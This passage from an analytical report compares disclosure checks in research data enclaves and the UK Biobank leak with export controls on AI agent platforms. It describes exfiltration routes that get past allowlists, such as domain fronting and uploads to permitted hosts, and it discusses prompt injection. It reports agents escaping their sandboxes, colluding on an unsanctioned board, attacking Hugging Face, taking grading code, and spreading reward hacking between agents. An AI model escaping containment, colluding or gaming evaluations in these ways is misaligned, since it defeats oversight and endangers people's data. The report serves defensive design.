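The most relevant recent trial took place at the Office for National Statistics, where two people independently check every output from a service that supports more than 800 projects. According to DARE UK's *SOAR*, the 14-month project compared how well SACRO and the existing manual checks identified disclosure risks, but the summary gives no figures for this comparison. An earlier update, DARE UK's *SOAR making research output checking faster and safer*, reported that SACRO's Python version and viewer worked inside the service, while the Stata and R versions had compatibility problems.

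SOAR and five other projects tried out new enclave tools and finished in 2026. According to DARE UK's summary of their joint findings, the remaining barriers have more to do with governance, policy and coordination than with technology alone. A seventh project, described in UK Data Service's *SOCRATES*, was due to run until October 2026 and produce evidence on whether partial automation makes checking more efficient without weakening security.

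Elizabeth Green, summarising the SACRO team's experience with real users in 2026, describes more mundane problems. Some researchers had old versions of their statistical software. Others used a Stata command that creates new variables and fits a regression at once, which SACRO could not interpret, so the team asked them to do the two steps separately. Cases like this will keep arising for any check that runs inside the analysis, because researchers can write the same calculation in many ways.

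All these projects use fixed rules that a person can read. No published trial appears to have tested a language model as a checker of statistical outputs. A model might help with tasks that rules handle badly, such as recognising what an unlabelled table contains, but nobody has shown how often it would be wrong.

### Should software assist checkers or replace them?

The SACRO project consulted enclave staff and members of the public, and set out eight principles in SACRO's *Consensus Statement on the use of Automation when Checking the Disclosure Risk* (2023). Twelve organisations had adopted them by the end of October 2023, including the Office for National Statistics and Health Data Research UK. In brief, the principles are:

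- Every output from confidential data that may leave an organisation should go through some form of disclosure check.
- Partial automation can save labour and improve security, and it frees staff for complex cases.
- Enclaves should also use the software to train staff where they can.
- Each enclave should choose how much risk to accept, including how many human checkers to use.
- Enclaves should monitor the error rates of both people and machines.
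- Robust testing, in enclaves across the UK and on varied data, should come before adoption.
- Staff need clear guidance and training.
- Automation need not involve AI, and developers who do use it should address public concerns and biased data.

Some services, including microdata.no and DataSHIELD, have gone further and removed the human checker. DataSHIELD is used to analyse health data held at several sites. Its users never see the records and can run only a restricted set of commands, and the software applies the disclosure rules itself. Researchers don't have to wait for a reviewer, but nobody checks whether a rule suits the case. Preen and colleagues point out that DataSHIELD allows maxima and minima and leaves zeros in tables, both of which depart from standard practice.

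The best argument for automation is that software with access to the records can test for dominance exactly. It is less clear how much this matters. Enclave staff said at the SACRO workshops that dominance is rarely a problem outside business data, and that researchers deal with it before they finish their analysis. Green and colleagues, however, think researchers often ignore it. The staff's impression is weak evidence, because checkers who can't see dominance would seldom notice it even if it were common.

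The main argument against full automation is that rules don't account for context. DARE UK's technical report includes a table of nursery school applications, sorted by the type of parents and the grade each application received. ACRO flags four of its 15 cells, all of them zeros. Three make up the whole "recommend" row, which may only mean that the nursery didn't use that grade. The fourth is in the "very recommend" row, where one group of parents has no applications and the other two have 132 and 196, so it does reveal something about that group. ACRO gives all four cells the same warning, and telling them apart requires someone who knows how the nursery grades applications.

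Both software and human checkers have trouble with combinations of outputs. ACRO tests each output as the researcher creates it and doesn't compare it with earlier ones, while a human checker may remember a similar table from last month. Preen and colleagues explain that enclaves often lack clear rules about which outputs to compare, and that finding and interpreting old outputs is much harder than testing a new one. Smith and colleagues call automatic checking for these combinations a "holy grail" and say that no enclave has a satisfactory solution.

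The evidence favours having software run every exact test and people handle exceptions, unfamiliar outputs and context. DARE UK's *Semi-automated Checking of Research Outputs and Support for AI (SACRO)* similarly separates measuring risk from deciding what to do about it. This division works only if the software can report that it can't assess an output, a capability Green and colleagues listed as essential in 2020.

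In practice, software that assists checkers can also replace some of them. The SACRO process, for example, lets an enclave use one human checker per output instead of two. Members of the public who were consulted worried that checkers might concentrate less after a green result. To judge the move to one checker, an enclave would need to know how often the software and the remaining checker both miss a disclosure. The consensus statement suggests monitoring incidents and counting how often the first checker stops an output, but those figures cover only the problems that somebody found.

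### Automatic checks for agents

ACRO works well when the command specifies the type of output and the software has access to the records behind it. Some AI agents' exports could meet both conditions. For example, if an agent needs to export a table of average wages, a tool outside its control could calculate the table, test it against the records and put the result straight into the airlock. But a chat message has no specified type, and software can't easily identify which records a sentence depends on, so dominance and threshold tests are of little use for most of what an agent writes.

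An agent's sandbox would also need stricter controls than ACRO has. For example, a researcher can start an ACRO session with a different settings file. The risk is small when the researcher is honest and the viewer shows the checker the limits, but an agent that could do the same might lower the threshold from ten to one. The checks should run where the agent can't change the tests, settings or checksums. The airlock should treat any file without a record from the checking tool as unchecked.

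Instant feedback teaches researchers to design safer tables, but an agent could use it to try hundreds of versions of a table, including some that express a forbidden fact in a permitted form, until one passed. ACRO lets researchers delete failed outputs before they submit the rest. With an agent, it would be safer to keep every attempt and show the checker how many there were.

Recomputation suits agents better than most researchers, because agents already do their work through commands that another machine can rerun. A clean sandbox could rerun the agent's declared code on its declared data and compare the resulting files with the ones the agent submitted. This requires fixed random seeds and saved copies of anything the code fetched from the internet. It would work for a table, a chart or a compiled program, but not for a message the model wrote itself, because a language model can word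 the same answer differently each time.

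## What do today's agent platforms check on the way out?

Most agent platforms control where an export may go and leave its content for the user to judge. OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code and NVIDIA's OpenShell rely mainly on restricting the network. GitHub Agentic Workflows, a system for running AI agents automatically on software projects, also holds everything an agent tries to publish until other programs have checked it. The settings below come from the makers' documentation between April and November 2026, and they change often.

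### One code change through GitHub's design

Suppose a team wants an agent to attempt a fix whenever somebody reports a bug. The team writes a workflow file with instructions for the agent and a header listing its "safe outputs", the kinds of output it may request. GitHub's *Safe Outputs* describes more than 50 types, such as opening an issue (a bug report or task), adding a label or creating a pull request. This team lists only pull requests. Many types are limited to one per run by default.

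The agent works on a copy of the code and has permission to read the project but not to write to it. Once it has a fix, it saves the change in its copy and calls a tool to request a pull request with a title and description. According to GitHub's *Safe Outputs MCP Gateway Specification* (2026), the tool runs in a separate container with no access to GitHub's API, so it can't create the pull request itself. It checks that the request has the right structure and adds it to a file. The agent gets back an identifier, which confirms only that the tool has recorded the request.

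When the agent finishes, the system exports its work as a patch, a text file showing every change since the agent received the code. The patch and the request go into GitHub's artifact storage. The specification forbids any other route between the agent and the job that acts on the request, because this storage keeps an audit log and makes tampering evident. Of the four platforms, this one comes closest to an enclave's airlock.

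The next step in GitHub's *Security Architecture* removes secrets, meaning credentials such as authentication tokens. It can remove only what the software recognises, so it does little to protect a trade secret written in ordinary prose.

A second AI agent then scans for threats. It runs in a separate job without write access, and reads the request, the patch and the team's original instructions. GitHub's *Threat Detection* specifies its answer as three true-or-false values (for prompt injection, a leaked secret and a malicious patch) and a list of reasons. If any value is true or the scan crashes, the run stops before it publishes anything. The team can add conventional scanners, such as TruffleHog, which searches for credentials. The team can also switch the scan off.

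GitHub's scan uses the same AI engine as the agent by default, so a weakness in the model could affect both. Anthropic hides the agent's prose from its automatic checker, but GitHub's scanner has to read the title and description the agent wrote, because they are part of the export. A manipulated agent could use that text to try to persuade the scanner to pass a bad patch.

If the scan finds nothing, another job starts, this one with permission to write to the project. It first applies the limits, which by default are one pull request per run, 100 files and 1,024 kilobytes, according to GitHub's *Safe Outputs (Pull Requests)*. It also refuses any patch that changes a protected file, such as the list of outside packages the project uses, an instruction file for AI agents, or anything in GitHub's own configuration folder. An agent that could edit these files might bring in a malicious package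 or rewrite the next agent's instructions. A team can relax this rule so that the job opens an issue for a person to review, but the code still reaches the project as a separate branch.

The job also cleans the title and description, for example by removing links to sites the team has not allowed. A link's address can contain stolen data, which the linked site receives as soon as somebody clicks. The job then fetches the latest version of the project, applies the patch to a new branch and opens the pull request. If someone has changed the same lines in the meantime, it applies the patch to the older version and leaves the conflict for a person to resolve. The pull request opens as a draft by default, and the agent cannot override that setting. GitHub doesn't start the project's automatic tests by default, so submitting the code isn't enough to make it run.

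A person will normally review the draft before merging it, but not every output gets a review. If the team had allowed comments, the job would post them as soon as they passed the automatic checks, and anyone could read them on a public project. An experimental output type can even merge pull requests once they meet the project's policy conditions. In its specification, GitHub rejects manual approval as a general solution because it creates "bottlenecks, defeating automation's purpose", while enclaves use manual approval despite the delays.

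GitHub acknowledges that an agent may still produce output that looks legitimate and stays within the limits but is wrong for its context. Even a team that allows only one issue per run allows up to 65,000 characters, enough for a long confidential document. The threat model does not cover covert channels, in which an agent passes information by a route nobody intended for communication.

GitHub also tries to reduce the number of manipulated agents that reach these checks. GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* describes a filter that decides what an agent may read, based on who wrote it and how it has been vetted. An agent that never sees a stranger's comment cannot follow instructions hidden in it. GitHub likewise keeps the notes that agents save for later runs in a separate store for each level of trust, so a run that handled untrusted text cannot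 leave notes for a more trusted one.

### Codex: no connection by default

According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, a task in the cloud version of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, has two phases. The setup phase installs the software the project needs, with access to the internet and any secrets the user has supplied. OpenAI removes the secrets before the agent phase starts, so the agent can't read them unless the setup script saved a copy in a file. By default, the agent also has no internet connection to send them over. The agent's work leaves the sandbox as a code change, which OpenAI advises users to review like any other pull request.

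Users can turn on internet access for Codex. OpenAI's *Agent internet access* lists three options: an empty allowlist, a preset list of about 70 domains that developers commonly need, or the whole internet. Users can also restrict the agent to GET, HEAD and OPTIONS, the request methods that normally fetch information instead of sending it. In OpenAI's example of the danger, a bug report asks Codex to run a short command, and Codex runs it. The command sends the project's latest commit message to an outside server with a POST request. Either an allowlist without that server or the limit on methods would have stopped the request.

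On a user's own computer, Codex also starts without network access and asks before running a command that needs it. If the user turns the network on, commands have unrestricted access, with no allowlist, unless the user also enables a separate proxy, which is off by default.

Users can have a reviewer agent answer approval requests for them. It looks for attempts to send data out, search for credentials, weaken security or destroy something. It refuses actions it rates as critical risks and allows high-risk ones only if the user has given enough authorisation. If the review fails or times out, the action doesn't run. But the reviewer sees only actions that need approval, so a command that contacts an already permitted domain can run without review.

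### Claude Code: a proxy that checks hostnames

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, usually runs on the developer's own machine. Anthropic provides a sandbox for the agent's shell commands, but it is off by default. The agent's tools for editing files and fetching web pages run outside the sandbox under separate permission rules.

With the sandbox on, the list of allowed domains starts empty. When a command tries to reach a new host, a proxy outside the sandbox holds the connection until the user allows or denies it. In auto mode, Claude lists the hosts a command needs, and a separate classifier model reviews them together with the command. The classifier's approval covers those hosts for that command only, while a user's approval lasts for the whole session.

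The proxy checks the hostname but by default doesn't decrypt the traffic, so it can't inspect what a command sends. This matters because sandboxed commands can by default read most of the computer, including files that hold credentials. Users can block those files or "mask" the credentials in them. With masking, a command reads only a placeholder, which the proxy replaces with the real value when the request goes to a permitted host. Any other host receives only the placeholder. Masking requires an experimental setting that lets the proxy decrypt traffic, but the proxy still doesn't filter content.

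Two other defaults favour convenience. If the sandbox can't start, Claude Code runs commands without it. If a command fails inside the sandbox, the agent may ask to run it again outside. An administrator can turn off both.

### OpenShell and NemoClaw: rules by program, method and path

OpenShell is NVIDIA's sandbox software for agents. NemoClaw uses it to run agents such as OpenClaw with a ready-made set of rules. These rules can be more specific than those of the other three platforms. According to NVIDIA's *Customize Sandbox Policies*, each rule names both the destinations and the programs that may contact them. For example, a rule that lets the package installer reach PyPI, the public registry of Python packages, doesn't give the agent's other programs access to it.

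If a rule marks a destination as "rest", meaning ordinary web requests, the proxy decrypts each request and checks its method and path too. NVIDIA's *Policy Schema Reference* gives the example of an agent that may read and write through GitHub's API but may not submit pull request reviews or change branch protection. Without that marking, OpenShell checks only the destination and the program before letting traffic through. Administrators can also set a destination to "audit", in which case OpenShell logs forbidden requests but lets them through.

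NemoClaw's starting rules are narrow. According to NVIDIA's *Network Policies*, OpenClaw can download from npm, the main JavaScript package registry, using only GET requests, and cannot access GitHub. The user then picks a tier. The default, "Balanced", adds common development services. "Personal" lets every program in the sandbox contact almost any host on the two standard web ports. NVIDIA warns that an agent on this tier can send workspace data or credentials to any service it can reach on those ports without an approval prompt.

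On the other tiers, OpenShell blocks a request to an unlisted host and shows it to the operator. If the operator approves, OpenShell adds the host to the rules for the rest of the session.

### The four platforms compared

| Platform | Destination rules | Content checks | Human approval | Records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub Agentic Workflows | Domain allowlist; writes go only to configured projects | Secret removal, AI scan, text cleaning, limits on files and size | Depends on the output type; pull requests open as drafts | Stored requests and patches, scan log, firewall log |
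| Codex | No network by default; optional limits on domains and, in the cloud, methods | None built in for permitted traffic; the user reviews the code | Locally, for network access and edits outside the workspace; a reviewer agent can stand in | Detailed event log, off by default |
| Claude Code sandbox | Empty allowlist; hostname only | None by default; a company can add its own inspecting proxy | For each new host; a classifier decides in auto mode | Blocked hosts appear in the command's result; a company's own proxy can log traffic |
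| OpenShell and NemoClaw | Host, port and program; method and path where marked | None for confidential material in a request | For unlisted hosts, except web traffic on the Personal tier | Log of denied requests with host, program and reason |

The approvals in this table involve quite different decisions. A reviewer of a GitHub pull request can read the whole change. A NemoClaw operator sees a host, a port and the program's name, but not the data the program is trying to send. The operator can use this information to refuse an unfamiliar domain, but not to tell whether a permitted service is about to receive a customer list. Approving a host also covers later requests that nobody has seen yet, while an enclave's approval applies to one version of one file. Users who see many such prompts may start approving them out of habit.

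The records differ in a similar way. GitHub stores requests and patches, so an investigator can see what an agent submitted. A log of denied connections helps an administrator fix a rule that is too strict, but it can't be used to find a request that was wrongly allowed. OpenAI's event log, when turned on, includes approval decisions and excerpts of the agent's tool output. These would help reconstruct an incident, but they are not a full copy of each export.

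### Why an allowed destination can still be an exit

A coding agent usually needs access to a code host and a package registry, both of which accept uploads from anyone with an account. An agent that can reach github.com to download a library can also create a public project, post a snippet or write a comment there if it has a working key. An agent that can reach a package registry might publish a package with stolen files inside. Downloads and uploads use the same hostname, so a rule that checks only the hostname can't distinguish them.

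Anthropic and Docker, whose software also runs agents in sandboxes, both warn that allowing a broad domain such as github.com can create a way to take data out. Codex's preset list of allowed domains still includes github.com, npm and PyPI, because an agent without them can't install much. The Cowork upload also went through an allowed address.

A program can also give the proxy a false hostname. In domain fronting, it names a permitted site and then, inside the encrypted connection, requests a different site hosted by the same provider. A proxy that doesn't decrypt the connection can check only the permitted name.

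Rules on methods and paths close many of these gaps. If an agent can only use GET, it can't upload a file in the usual way. It could still put data in the address it requests, but only someone with access to the server's records would see it. On a public code host, that is normally the company running the site, not the attacker. A path rule can allow writing only to the team's own project, so the agent can't write to an attacker's account on the same site.

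GitHub's design removes the agent's write permission, which protects the team's own projects even if someone takes over the agent, but it doesn't necessarily protect the data. If the firewall lets the agent reach GitHub and a planted instruction supplies the attacker's key, the agent could try to upload files directly, bypassing the safe outputs. The network rules would have to block the upload.

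Even a perfect destination rule can't prevent an agent from sending sensitive data to a permitted destination. If an agent pastes a customer's details into a comment on its own team's public project, the host, account, method and path are all correct, so only a check of the content could stop the comment.

### How OpenAI contains its own research models

OpenAI applies stricter rules to models it is still developing. It began tightening them in August 2026, after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a July test. SecurityWeek reported that jobs running untrusted or model-written code must now use stronger sandboxes. OpenAI also rearranged its network so that an attacker who takes over one job can't use that job alone to reach the internet or the company's internal systems. In September a research model gained limited internet access, and OpenAI paused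 training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes the arrangements since then. Frontier training runs have no live internet access, so a model has no permitted website to misuse. OpenAI's strongest models continually test the containment for weaknesses. A central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order.

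A halt limits the damage but can't recover data that has already left. At 100 megabits per second, a connection can carry more than 400 megabytes in 35 seconds, and those seconds start only after a person or monitoring program has noticed the problem and ordered the halt. The halt therefore backs up the rule against outside connections but can't replace a check before release. Most customers' agents couldn't work under that rule, because they need current packages and documentation and have to deliver their work somewhere.

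### Enclave practices that are missing

None of the four platforms describes checking an agent's past exports together. GitHub's limits apply to each run, and its threat scan covers only that run's material. A workflow that runs every hour and may post one comment per run can therefore post 24 comments a day, each of which passes separately. The other three platforms mainly record connections and events, so they may have no earlier content to compare. Enclaves haven't solved this problem either, but OpenSAFELY asks researchers to identify related tables.

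Enclaves also prevent researchers from turning off the checks on their own output. On the agent platforms, the person who wants the work done often chooses the settings, and may disable GitHub's threat scan, leave Claude Code's sandbox off or pick NemoClaw's Personal tier. Companies can remove some of these choices. For example, Anthropic lets administrators require the sandbox, stop Claude Code from starting without it, and let its commands reach only domains the company has approved.

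Finally, an enclave's checker knows which data a result came from and gets the counts behind it. GitHub's scanner has the team's instructions, which can help it detect an export unrelated to the task. But it has no access to the agent's live environment, and GitHub's description of the scanner's inputs doesn't mention a list of the confidential files the agent opened. If software outside the agent's control kept such a list, a platform could let routine comments through and hold any that the agent writes after reading customer records.

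## What happens when the exporter breaks the rules?

Many of an enclave's checks start from the exporter's own description of a file, so they can pass a harmful file if the exporter lies about it. In April 2026 UK Biobank, a British health-research charity, learned that people with access to its data had apparently exported participants' records as if they were research results. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped environments meant to isolate them. Neither case fits what most advice about output checking assumes about the exporter.

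### What an honest exporter saves the checker

The 2024 manual by Green and colleagues makes three assumptions about researchers' honesty that save the checker some work, and calls them reasonable and well evidenced. If researchers don't falsify outputs, the checker can trust that a column headed "mean blood pressure" contains means, and go straight to checking whether any of them covers too few people. If researchers don't hide information, the checker only has to look at what the file displays. If they tell the truth about exceptions, the checker can accept their statement that a count of four refers to hospitals, not patients.

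The manual sets out penalties for careless or uncooperative researchers. A service can suspend their access or put them under special measures that delay their requests. But these penalties suit people who submit unsafe work openly, because a service can't apply them to someone whose file looks fine.

Any evidence that researchers are honest is incomplete, because a researcher who successfully disguises data as a result looks honest in the enclave's records. Researchers' incentives are a stronger reason to assume honesty. Anyone who smuggles data out risks losing their access or their job, and gains little unless they want to sell it or pass it on, since they can already study it inside the enclave.

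### How participants' records left UK Biobank

UK Biobank holds health records, measurements and genetic data from 500,000 people who joined between 2006 and 2010. When it opened to researchers in 2012, they downloaded de-identified copies of the data, without names or NHS numbers. Their institutions signed a contract that barred them from sharing the copies and required them to delete everything when the project ended. UK Biobank opened a cloud platform to all its researchers in 2021 and made it the default in mid-2024. After the incident, the charity's board set up an oversight committee to investigate, and UK Biobank (2026) published the committee's findings in June.

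The platform marked UK Biobank's own files as non-downloadable in every project's workspace. Researchers could download files they had made themselves, because they needed to take their results away to publish them. Only a written rule restricted what those files could contain. UK Biobank's *Guidance on Data Downloads and Exemptions* allowed summary results, such as aggregated statistics and graphs, and banned all data on individuals, including variables that researchers had created on the platform. No person or program checked these files against the rule before researchers downloaded them.

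The platform's software therefore checked only where a file came from, not what was in it. If somebody altered a protected table and saved it as a new file, the new file counted as their own work. The committee believes that this is how the data got out in all three cases it examined.

UK Biobank said that it followed the Five Safes, but its version of "safe outputs" was a review of researchers' publications. Staff compared each publication with the approved project and checked that the authors included the registered researchers. A review like this happens long after the results have left the platform, and it misses any file that nobody publishes. A month before the incident, *Annex 4 UK Biobank* (March 2026), by the British medical privacy campaign group medConfidential, described the platform as "seemingly without output checking".

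UK Biobank already knew it lacked an output check. In 2025 it had agreed with NHS England and the government to keep GP records off the platform until it had one, and it began procuring one in February 2026. Protection of the records already on the platform, including diagnoses from other health services, still depended on researchers following the rules.

### Three listings and a tip

On 14 April an anonymous researcher, presumably in China, emailed UK Biobank to say that its data were for sale on Xianyu, a consumer marketplace owned by Alibaba. Over the next three days, staff went through more than 160 listings from about 100 sellers. Most offered help with analysis, or summary statistics that anyone could download for free. Three listings, including the one in the email, appeared to offer participants' data.

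The first listing described tables covering all 500,000 participants, with coded diagnoses. UK Biobank approached the seller as a potential buyer and received screenshots, which its analysts traced to a project at the Second Xiangya Hospital. The lead researcher there said a postgraduate who wasn't registered on the project had used a colleague's login, exported the data and offered it for sale. Another listing led to Tongji Hospital, where a temporary employee, also unregistered, had used a registered researcher's account.

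The remaining listing is still unexplained. A screenshot in it matched a project at Beijing Chao-Yang Hospital. The hospital got a dataset from the seller for its own inquiry, and UK Biobank traced that dataset to a different project, led by a hospital in Shanghai.

Alibaba removed the listings, and UK Biobank believes that nobody bought the data. UK Biobank can't verify much of this account because it depends heavily on what the institutions reported. The research platform's logs go back to mid-2024 but may be incomplete. The project behind the first listing also held copies it had downloaded legally in earlier years, so the conclusion that the listed data were taken from the research platform relies largely on what the postgraduate admitted to the lead researcher.

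The minister who announced the incident told the Commons that it was "a legitimate download" by an accredited organisation, not a cyber-attack. Five days later, according to Parallel Parliament's *UK Biobank Data* (2026), a Liberal Democrat speaker in the Lords replied that the problem was that the platform had allowed the download.

The committee's findings make the minister's description look too generous. In two of the three cases, the institution was accredited but the person using the account was not. The manual's list omits the assumption that whoever is logged in is the person who took the training and signed the forms. Vetting and training did nothing to restrain someone using a borrowed account. A check on the file could still have worked, because it doesn't depend on who is logged in.

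The other safeguards didn't catch the sellers either. The platform's supplier checked for unusual downloads only after they had happened. UK Biobank also paid a company to monitor the internet and the dark web, but it missed every listing. The independent risk expert who advised the committee concluded that without the tip, the charity might not have found out.

None of this shows that researchers are generally dishonest. UK Biobank emailed 28,582 of them when it closed the platform, and its investigation confirmed three listings, or about one for every 9,500 researchers. There may have been more improper exports, since searching a marketplace finds only data that somebody has advertised. The sellers didn't have to deceive a checker, so the case is weak evidence of how researchers behave when someone inspects their files. Even if nearly all researchers are honest, that isn't enough protection,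 because one export can contain half a million people's records.

The contracts also had weaknesses. By June, about 700 institutions whose agreements with UK Biobank had ended still hadn't confirmed that they had deleted their copies of the data. Many may have deleted them and just be slow with the paperwork, but UK Biobank can't tell which without an audit.

### Adding a check after the breach

UK Biobank closed the platform to everyone on 23 April, the day of the Commons statement, and stopped analyses that were still running. It banned the individuals and institutions it held responsible. Thousands of researchers who had done nothing wrong also lost access, and some wrote in about deadlines they had missed or might miss for theses, conferences and funded work.

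The obvious remedy was to have people check every file, as OpenSAFELY does. UK Biobank says nearly 5,000 researchers use the platform each month and that checking their files by hand would take around 80 full-time staff, though the committee puts it at 80 or more. Each checker would then serve about 60 researchers a month, or three every working day. OpenSAFELY as a whole averaged about 28 requests a month in 2021 and 2022.

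UK Biobank is instead buying an automated airlock in two parts. The first is the holding area for files, which it planned to have working by October or November 2026. The second is a "decision engine" that will use AI to judge whether a file contains results or may contain participants' data. The committee's detailed timetable shows the decision engine being completed between April and June 2027, though UK Biobank has elsewhere said early 2027 and the end of 2026.

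Size limits won't help UK Biobank much. OpenSAFELY's limit of 5,000 rows per table would force someone to split 500,000 records into at least 100 files, which a checker would probably notice. But a genetic study can legitimately produce a results file with millions of rows, one for each variant it tested, so UK Biobank can't refuse a file just because it is long.

The decision engine will also have a different job from SACRO, which identifies the type of output from the researcher's command. UK Biobank's engine has to determine whether a file contains results at all, when the exporter may have altered it to look as if it does. A trial on ordinary files would show how often the engine delays honest researchers, but testers would have to include deliberately disguised files to measure how often it lets those through.

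The committee writes that an incident like this "should no longer be possible" once either kind of check is in place. That is too confident about an automatic system that suppliers haven't finished building, and the committee sets no limit on how many harmful files the system may miss. The committee does describe the system as a way to sort files and reduce human review, so doubtful files could still go to a person. If UK Biobank let the system approve every file without human review, an exporter who found one kind of file that it misjudged could exploit that error repeatedly.

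UK Biobank holds the original records, which gives it an advantage over a checker who sees only the outgoing file. Its analysts traced data to particular projects from a few screenshots. Software could similarly compare a file with the original records before the file leaves, though it would catch copied records less reliably the more the exporter had changed them.

An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre called the move to the platform the most important change, because it deals with a vulnerability "built on trust". But the platform had been the default for almost two years when the listings appeared, and the committee believes the data came from it. Although moving researchers onto the platform reduced the number of copies in circulation, UK Biobank still had to trust them about every file they took off it.

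The reopening plan removes that trust at first by allowing no downloads. *UKB-RAP*, the chief executive's message to researchers (Collins, 2026), set out a phased return from September, with a manual check of limited capacity added later in the year and the automated check by early 2027. According to UK Biobank's *When will the UKB-RAP re-open?*, outside experts first had to confirm that the platform was secure, and the government bodies that supply health data had to be satisfied too. UK Biobank also planned to restrict uploads from untrusted sources.

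UK Biobank missed the September date. According to Caixin's *闲鱼泄露健康数据事件溯源 英国生物银行将加强审查* (2026), a Chinese news report, Collins announced on 22 October that a security firm had approved the platform, but UK Biobank was still waiting for the government and the health-data controllers. On 26 November the University of Manchester's *UoM UK Biobank Users Dec meeting* (2026) invited researchers to hear about the "staged reopening" and what they could take off the platform.

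### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

The July incident involved many more exporters. OpenAI was evaluating the cybersecurity skills of agents it had supposedly isolated from one another. The agents broke into Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*, published in August 2026, METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 had joined the attack.

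Some agents also got into OpenAI's own systems. According to an OpenAI account quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (November 2026), five agents built on other agents' work to run commands on the company's research computers on 19 July. They changed the evaluation's settings and retrieved private grading code.

So the agents had at least three ways out of their sandboxes: to one another, to another company's systems, and to their developer's internal computers. The route between agents is the easiest to overlook. A message from one sandbox to another may never cross the public internet, so a filter on outside connections might miss it. The message is still an export from the first sandbox, and it lets one agent use what another has found. A similar failure in an enclave would be researchers on separate projects passing each other files without the operator's knowledge.

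UK Biobank knew that results files left its platform unchecked, and had started buying a way to check them. If OpenAI believed that its agents were isolated, its problem was different, because it would have seen no reason to check what left through an exit it thought was closed. The company's later ban on live internet access during frontier training addresses only one of the three routes.

METR concluded that the agents' main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluation was scored, rather than stealing the answer keys. They are hard to classify as mistaken, careless, manipulated or deceptive exporters, because they attacked another company to get something connected with their assigned task. But a checker at the exit doesn't need to know an exporter's motive. UK Biobank's committee still doesn't know the sellers' motives or who stood to benefit, and checking the sellers' files would have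 been just as useful.

Agents that run on the same model have had the same training, so a weakness in one is likely to be present in the rest. Finding one dishonest researcher in an enclave reveals little about the others, who have different employers, characters and reasons to behave. With many agents running, a checking service staffed for an occasional bad export could face hundreds in one day.

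### What replaces training, contracts and sanctions?

Each control that enclaves use on researchers has some equivalent for agents, but the equivalents have different weaknesses.

| Control on researchers | Nearest equivalent for agents | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Vetting | Testing the model before use | The agent may behave differently in real work |
| Training | The developer's training, plus written instructions | Planted text or a difficult task can lead the agent away from them |
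| Contract | Permissions that software outside the agent enforces | They cover only the actions and exits that somebody thought of |
| Sanctions | Legal liability for the company that builds or runs the agent | They arrive after the harm |
| Colleagues who report misconduct | Monitoring software and complete logs | Somebody has to notice and act on the alerts |

A company can shut an agent down, but there is little reason to expect the threat of shutdown to restrain an agent the way the threat of losing a job would restrain a researcher. Sanctions can still reach the organisation behind the agent, much as UK Biobank contracted with institutions and banned whole hospitals. On 16 November California sued OpenAI, alleging that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public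 by building AI without safeguards* (November 2026). Lawsuits like this give companies a reason to pay for better checks, but this one came four months after the break-in, and a lawsuit can't stop an export in the middle of a task.

For an AI agent, the nearest thing to a contract is an instruction. A company can tell its agent never to send customer records outside, and the agent will probably comply most of the time, just as researchers presumably followed UK Biobank's rule about results files most of the time. If the company removes the agent's ability to contact outside addresses, the protection no longer depends on whether the agent follows the instruction. Instructions are still useful for harms that permissions can't describe, such as the disclosure of a confidential fact in an otherwise routine message, but then something other than the agent has to check the message.

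Training is harder to compare, because a researcher's course lasts a few hours and covers disclosure, while a developer shapes nearly everything about how a model behaves. The results of a developer's training vary widely between models. Gray Swan, a security startup, measured how often agents cheated on tasks across 25 scenarios for its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (December 2026). OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1% and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%.

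In a thousand runs like these, GPT-6.2 Astra would cheat in about eight and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 628. A company could therefore give its checkers far less to catch by choosing its model carefully. But even the lowest rate is too high for a checker to assume that every agent is honest, especially since a company may run thousands of tasks a day.

But these percentages measure how often agents cheated, not how often they exported something harmful. An agent can fake a test result without sending out anything confidential, and an agent that never cheats may still publish a password by mistake or obey instructions planted in a file. Gray Swan's scenarios may also give agents more or less reason to cheat than ordinary work does. Its percentages can't be fairly compared with UK Biobank's three listings either, because Gray Swan was monitoring its runs for cheating, while UK Biobank counted only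 the offences that came to light.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

A rate measured on agents working alone may also underestimate the rate for agents working together. Sumer Vaid tested this in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (November 2026), using 17 experiments with six frontier models and about 20,000 agents. Reward hacking means getting a high score without doing the task as intended. Vaid preregistered the experiments, recording the plan before collecting the results so that nobody could adjust the analysis to suit them.

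Among agents that rarely cheated when working alone, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. Rejecting the teammate's cheat did little to prevent this, and agents that had started cheating continued to do so on new tasks. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of those without one.

If harmful exports spread in the same way, a false release would do more damage among agents than in an enclave, because every agent that saw the first file get out might try something similar. Refusals would do much less to deter other agents, since agents in Vaid's experiments that saw a cheat fail were still likely to copy it. It would be safer to send the reasons for a refusal only to the agent that attempted the export, and to keep the attempt out of the shared record that its teammates read.

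Spot checks would also need a different design. Random sampling, as in Denmark, is sensible if one person's bad output is unrelated to anyone else's. In Vaid's networks, a checker would expect to find about 44 cheats among 100 agents with cheating neighbours, but two among 100 agents without. One bad export is therefore a good reason to inspect everything from the agents in contact with its sender.

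Vaid's experiments measured cheating on tasks and did not test whether agents copy each other in smuggling out data. Developers may have trained their models to treat a data leak as more serious than a gamed score, so leaking might spread less. Hundreds of agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, which was much worse than gaming scores, and that is a reason to doubt that agents stop at gaming scores. But one incident is poor evidence of imitation, because similar models given the same test might have reached the same idea separately.

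### Checks that work without an honest exporter

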